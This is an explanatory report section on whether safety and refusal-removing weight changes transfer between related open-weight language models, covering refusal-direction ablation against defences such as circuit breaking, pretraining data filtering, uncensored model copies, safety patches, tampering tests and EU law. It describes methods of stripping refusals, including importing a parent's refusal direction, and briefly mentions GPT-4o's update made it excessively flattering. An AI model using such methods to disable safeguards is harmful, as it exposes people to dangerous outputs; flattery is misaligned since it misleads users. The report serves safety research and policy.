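In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing an imported change. They estimated the refusal direction in an ordinary Instruct model and removed it from the activations of versions with added defences. For comparison, they also removed each defended model's own refusal direction.

One of the defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to shift its activations on harmful material away from what they would normally be. DeepRefusal, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed at random layers and words. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

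| Defence | Llama 3 8B, own direction | Llama 3 8B, parent's direction | Llama 2 7B, own direction | Llama 2 7B, parent's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.5% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Extra refusal training | 83.5% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 20.7% |
| Circuit breaking | 1.2% | 48.0% | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

Llama 3 with circuit breaking resisted almost every attack that used a direction estimated from the model itself, but attacks that used its parent's direction succeeded about half the time. Circuit breaking had probably disturbed the estimate without removing the model's dependence on the original signal. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, with its own direction working better than its parent's. Resistance to deliberate removal is therefore a separate property from resistance to a change imported from another model, in practice as well as in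 theory.

DeepRefusal resisted the parent's direction in both models, but the test was close to what it had been trained on. Before training, Xie and colleagues computed one fixed direction by the same procedure as the parent's, apparently from the same Instruct model, and trained the defence to withstand that direction's removal. A different imported direction might have been a more effective attack. The experiment also edits activations instead of copying a weight change, and it leaves out fine-tuning attacks.

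### Knowledge that a model never learned

All these methods suppress something the model can already do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop a model from learning it. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the text, while for others they left out documents that a filter had linked to biological threats.

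The filter flagged documents that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining text and 9% of the text in a shorter final stage. A gentler version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and removed about 5% of that stage's text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

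The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, which hid the alternative answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on scientific text about the missing subject, by updating all the weights and by using LoRA adapters. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing defences added after pretraining.

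Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. For this kind of knowledge, filtering therefore did well against both ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to undo it. Filtering also suits a base model better than refusal training does, because a developer who starts from the base model doesn't get refusals that exist only in the Instruct version.

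Filtering can't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Filtering also does not reliably control a model's willingness to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, which had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which require no special knowledge. Even for facts, the details of the filter may matter, since Casper and colleagues cite a study in which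 filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

The experiment also used fairly weak models with no chat training, and its knowledge questions are only a proxy for dangerous ability. Running ten thousand training steps is not much harder for someone who can already run a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make.

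### Why a small adapter restores behaviour more easily than knowledge

A suppressed ability is still in the weights, so an adapter only has to undo the suppression. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has.

Suppose a layer would produce the useful output k(x), but safety training has added a suppressing signal, so that the output is

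k(x) − (a·x)b

The vector a detects a harmful request, and the vector b blocks the answer. Adding the rank-one change baᵀ restores k(x) exactly for every subject that the same signal suppresses.

If the model never learned the subject, the adapter has to supply k(x) itself. A rank-8 adapter changes a matrix's output along only eight directions, so in a single matrix it can produce at most eight answers whose activations point in independent directions. Real adapters can store more than this because they change many layers and can represent facts approximately. But someone still has to collect the facts and train the adapter on them, whereas switching off a refusal requires no new facts about the subject.

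However, someone could teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data and share the result as an adapter, which might work on other descendants of the same filtered base. An adapter trained on an unfiltered model is less likely to work on a filtered one if the two were pretrained separately.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of copying a weight change from an unprotected sibling to a protected model. Casper and colleagues note that research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, and that nobody has studied merging and low-rank edits as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

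A suitable test would start with one base model and produce a protected and an unprotected version, with post-training that differs only in the protection. Researchers would then give both versions the same ordinary fine-tuning, since a safeguard has to survive in descendants as well as in the original release. They would then apply a refusal-removing change made on an unprotected model to the protected models and measure its effect.

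The test would also need a second unprotected sibling that receives the same change. Without it, if the change had no effect on the protected model, we couldn't tell whether the defence worked or the change doesn't transfer to siblings at all. If the change raised harmful answers by 60 percentage points on the unprotected sibling and by 15 on the protected one (invented figures), the defence would have blocked three quarters of the effect. The full comparison would also include a change made directly on the protected model and a random change of equal size.

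A filtered model needs a test of factual accuracy as well as the usual tests of safety and capability, because it may comply with a dangerous request but give a wrong answer.

The same design could show whether attackers can reuse one attacker's work in breaking a tamper-resistant model. If the model resists thousands of training steps, removing its safeguards the first time takes a lot of compute. But if the resulting weight change also works on other models built on the same base, anyone who downloads it can remove those models' safeguards without repeating the training.

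## What does transfer mean for releasing open-weight models?

The more easily weight changes transfer between models descended from the same open-weight model, the more of those models a single repair or attack can affect.

### Descendants, copies and uncensored models

Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. Much of what people download comes from intermediaries, who compress, fine-tune and adapt other people's models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the site's download records and found that this layer of developers is growing. Among models created in the year to August 2025, a community group had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 9.6%.

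Garcia, May and colleagues at the company 10a Labs searched the same site for uncensored models, meaning models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Their study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), lists 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Repackaging usually means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on an ordinary computer.

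The copies keep a model available after its maker's page is gone. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues report that copies of its models still circulate.

These counts measure copying rather than adapter transfer. Someone who repackages an uncensored model copies its finished weights, so the copy behaves much like the original. The study did not record whether any of the originals were made by moving a change between models that share a base. It also counted pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights. A language model sorted the pages in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

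Attackers currently seem to have little need for transfer. In late 2025, a new tool made it possible to remove refusals with a single command, and one person used it on models from 72 families in 79 days. Reusing an old edit therefore saves little work. It would save much more on a model trained to resist tampering, where removing refusals the first time is hard.

### Who has to install what

A safety adapter protects only the models that somebody attaches it to. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot has good reason to install one, but a person who wants harmful answers will leave it off. Safety adapters are therefore mostly useful against accidents, such as when fine-tuning makes a medical chatbot stop refusing some harmful requests. A refusal-removing change needs much less cooperation, because one person can publish it for anyone who wants it.

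Attackers can also tolerate more failures. Suppose that a refusal-removing change made for one model has a 30% chance of working on a given sibling (an invented figure). Somebody who tries ten such changes has a chance of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

that at least one will work. This assumes that the changes succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic for the attacker, since changes made for the same family would probably tend to fail together. But the attacker can see straight away which ones work. A safety adapter that works on 90% of siblings leaves one in ten unprotected, and the people who run those models may never find out.

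### Safety fixes as small patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed fixing flaws in language models the way software companies fix them between major versions, by sending out small patches. The patch is a block of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every input. The vendor trains it to make the released model answer as a safer reference model would, then sends it to customers, who add it to their own copies. For Llama 2 7B, the patch has about 200,000 parameters, or 0.003% of the model's size.

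On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the patch cut toxicity by 69%. A LoRA adapter about 200 times as large cut it by 73%. The patch added 2.5% overhead when running the model, compared with 24% for the adapter.

Combining patches was much harder. The patch for toxicity lowered the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43% on a set of difficult prompts. When Arif and colleagues averaged it with a patch for gender bias, the rate went back up to 100%. Their best combination was a single patch trained on both problems in turn, with some of the earlier examples repeated, and its rate was 58%. A vendor with several flaws to fix would therefore need to retrain the patch for each new flaw.

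The patch changes a model's input, not its weights, so these results provide little evidence about whether weight changes transfer. Arif and colleagues also trained each patch on the model that would use it. A customer who fine-tuned that model would need to check that the patch still worked.

Everyone who runs a copy would have to apply the patch, including companies, developers of fine-tunes and home users, and many of them would never hear about it. Intermediaries could help, because a few of them supply many of the copies. If the fix were a low-rank adapter, an intermediary could add its update BA to the weights W before repackaging the model, and users would get the fix without doing anything. A patch made of artificial tokens is less convenient, because the user's software has to insert it into every request. Accounts that specialise in uncensored models would have no reason to distribute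 either kind of patch.

### Does a public base already set the lowest level of safety?

One argument for worrying less about descendants is that anyone can already download the base model, which refuses few requests, so releasing another unsafe descendant supposedly gives them nothing new. The "safety floor" argument in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* is a version of this that covers only mixtures of an Instruct model with its base.

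Cost and skill strongly affect what people make from a public base model. The broader argument overlooks this by assuming that anything people could make from the base is effectively available already. The base models were public throughout, but people published about 89 uncensored originals a month before the one-command tool appeared, when removing refusals took some knowledge of a model's internals. Over the next four and a half months, they published an average of about 338 a month.

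Some of that growth might have happened anyway, but judging by the first month's figures, the tool seems to have mostly added to existing production. It accounted for 132 originals in November 2025, or 55.5% of the total. Other methods accounted for about 106, slightly more than the earlier monthly average.

Ease of installation also seems to matter. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. They classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the tool's release, around when a popular service made uncensored models easy to install. This timing fits the idea that people use what is convenient, but it doesn't prove that easier installation caused the increase.

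Descendants can also be more capable than their base. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. For example, Meta's post-training made Llama 3.1 8B much better at maths. A base model that is too weak or erratic to help with a serious crime today could have a descendant that is able to help, perhaps through methods invented after the base's release.

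The argument fails completely for a base model whose developer filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data, because someone who teaches the model that knowledge and publishes the result creates a descendant more dangerous than the base.

Releasing a near-duplicate, such as another compressed copy of a model that already has dozens of uncensored copies, still adds little risk. But the argument supports more caution when a developer is deciding whether to release a base model, because the relevant risk comes from the most harmful descendant that other people could make from it with few resources.

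### What open weights make possible

Most research on transfer would be impossible without public weights. Arditi and colleagues needed models' activations to find the refusal direction, and Huang and colleagues needed the base and chat versions of Llama 2 to transfer its chat training to a Chinese-language model. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

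Open weights also let outsiders repair a model without waiting for its developer. Bhardwaj and colleagues restored much of the safety of fine-tuned Llama 2 models using nothing from Meta beyond the published weights. Only the owner of a closed model can fix a similar flaw, though that fix can reach every user at once.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of them, though it cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. It also notes that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as proof of safety. Casper and colleagues add that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate power in a few companies. They consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that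 of closed ones.

### Should the base and Instruct versions come out together?

Publishing both the base model and its safety-trained version reveals the weight difference between them. Defenders can use that difference to build safety vectors or as the reference that Safe LoRA needs. Researchers can test whether an adapter still works after post-training, which Lowet and Kurzeja could not do for Nemotron because its base was not public. Attackers can weaken the safety training by mixing the base model's weights back in.

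How much extra help the base gives attackers depends on the safeguard. Ordinary refusal training is so easy to remove from an Instruct model that withholding the base would protect very little, and researchers would lose a lot. The case for withholding it is stronger when a developer has added a defence that hides or disguises the refusal signal, because attackers can study an undefended parent instead, as Xie and colleagues showed for circuit breaking in Llama 3.

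A developer who relies on this kind of defence would therefore have to keep every unprotected checkpoint private, including earlier releases of the same model. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem, so the developer can publish both versions.

### Which relatives belong in a tampering test?

A tampering test measures how unsafe a model becomes after somebody deliberately modifies it. Casper and colleagues argue that developers need such tests to judge the risk of a release, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them.

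The evidence on transfer suggests testing changes imported from relatives as well as attacks on the new model itself.

| Relative | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The previous version of the model | Attackers can try existing changes on the new version almost for free, and Llama 3.0's post-training worked well on Llama 3.1 |
| An unprotected parent or sibling | A change made there avoids any defence that misleads people who study the protected model |
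| Typical fine-tunes | Ordinary training may already have weakened the safeguard |
| Compressed copies | Many people run these instead of the original |
| Merges with popular siblings | Merging can dilute the model's safety training or bring in harmful changes |

Nobody can test every combination, so a developer would have to concentrate on the most popular relatives and the cheapest attacks. The results would be more useful if they included the cost of each attack. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the money alone would deter almost nobody from attacking a model that resists that many steps.

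Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had reported a tampering test. Six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. They also found no tampering tests for a group of image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. The survey covers releases up to October 2025, and developers may have run tests without publishing them.

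### Withdrawing or patching a flawed release

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update after finding that it had made the model excessively flattering. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Deleting the official page would stop some new downloads, but existing copies would still work and their owners could keep sharing them.

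A developer can reduce the need to withdraw a model by releasing it in stages. It might first offer the model through its own servers or to a limited group of testers, fix the problems that emerge, and only then publish the weights. The developer could also keep some layers on its servers while users run the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are few of them.

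After a full release, the developer can publish corrected weights and ask hosting sites and intermediaries to replace their copies. This does nothing for models that other people have already fine-tuned from the flawed version. Their owners could start again from the corrected weights, or add the difference between the corrected and flawed versions:

θ_fixed = θ_tuned + (θ_corrected − θ_flawed)

Applying the correction to a fine-tune is another sibling transfer, so it could fail or damage what the fine-tune has learned. The developer could test the correction on a few popular fine-tunes before recommending it. A poisoned base would be the most urgent case, and the developer would need a list of the models descended from it to warn their owners.

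### Tracing a model's ancestry

There is no complete list of which models descend from which base. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) estimated that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees of models from labels that people had supplied, so the trees leave out undeclared relationships.

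The weights can show some of what the labels omit. Horwitz and colleagues found that the distance between two models' weights correlates closely with the number of steps between them in the family tree (0.99 in a family of 21 models). Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. The researchers inferred the order from the number of unusually large or small weights, which tends to grow during pretraining and shrink during fine-tuning.

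Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine which of two related models is the parent by adding a third relative. Suppose a parent has weights θ and its two children have weights θ + u and θ + v. The directions from the parent to the children are u and v, which are usually almost at right angles. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are −u and v − u, which are more similar because both contain −u. The parent is therefore probably the model from which the directions to the other two are least similar.

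If u and v are equally long and exactly at right angles, the cosine is 0 from the parent and 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the child. In general, let ρ be the cosine between u and v. The test gives the right answer when

ρ < ‖u‖ / (2‖v‖)

The test can therefore give the wrong answer when the child has barely changed and the third model has changed a lot. If u is a tenth as long as v, a cosine of just 0.06 between them is enough for the test to identify the child as the parent.

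Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families, and it got 95.3% of parent–child decisions right. A version that compares only the main directions of each weight change also identified the original base in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent–child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The correct answers came from Hugging Face labels, so undeclared steps in a model's history could have affected the scores.

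The method works only within a known family, so another test must first identify which models are related. It also assumes that each model has one parent, but a merged model has several. Casper and colleagues warn that mapping how all the models on a site are related could take millions of comparisons with current methods, and that people may deliberately hide where a model came from. Shuffling a model's hidden units, as Tan and colleagues did to protect private fine-tunes, would defeat any method that simply subtracts one set of weights from another.

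### Does a small adapter trigger duties under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the organisation that developed it and put it on the market. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a person who modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rule of thumb, the modification must take more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

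If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Training an adapter falls far below this threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train a model of that size on roughly five trillion more to reach the threshold. An adapter trained on 20 million tokens uses about 1/250,000 of that. Removing a refusal direction may involve no training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning does not make the modifier a provider.

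The rule therefore spares people who make safety adapters extra paperwork, but it also spares people who remove refusals. The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes, because a very small edit can switch off most of its refusals. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle decide that a small change had significantly raised a model's systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

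Modifiers who cross the threshold normally have duties only for their own changes. For example, they must document the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, they take on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Refusal removal is small and easy to foresee, which suggests that the original provider of a model with systemic risk should account for it when assessing a release. The law presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whereas Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 × 10²³, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

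The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026, but these rules for general-purpose models remain in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open-weight model could end its official distribution but could not erase the copies on people's computers.

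One new rule could affect small adapters because it depends on what a system produces, regardless of how much computing went into it. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, explains that the ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if their provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. According to another legal briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this second part applies only where the output requires no "significant technical modification". A company that builds an image generator around an adapter made to produce such material would clearly be covered. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who publishes only the adapter file, because it refers to AI systems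 and an adapter does nothing until a user attaches it to a model.
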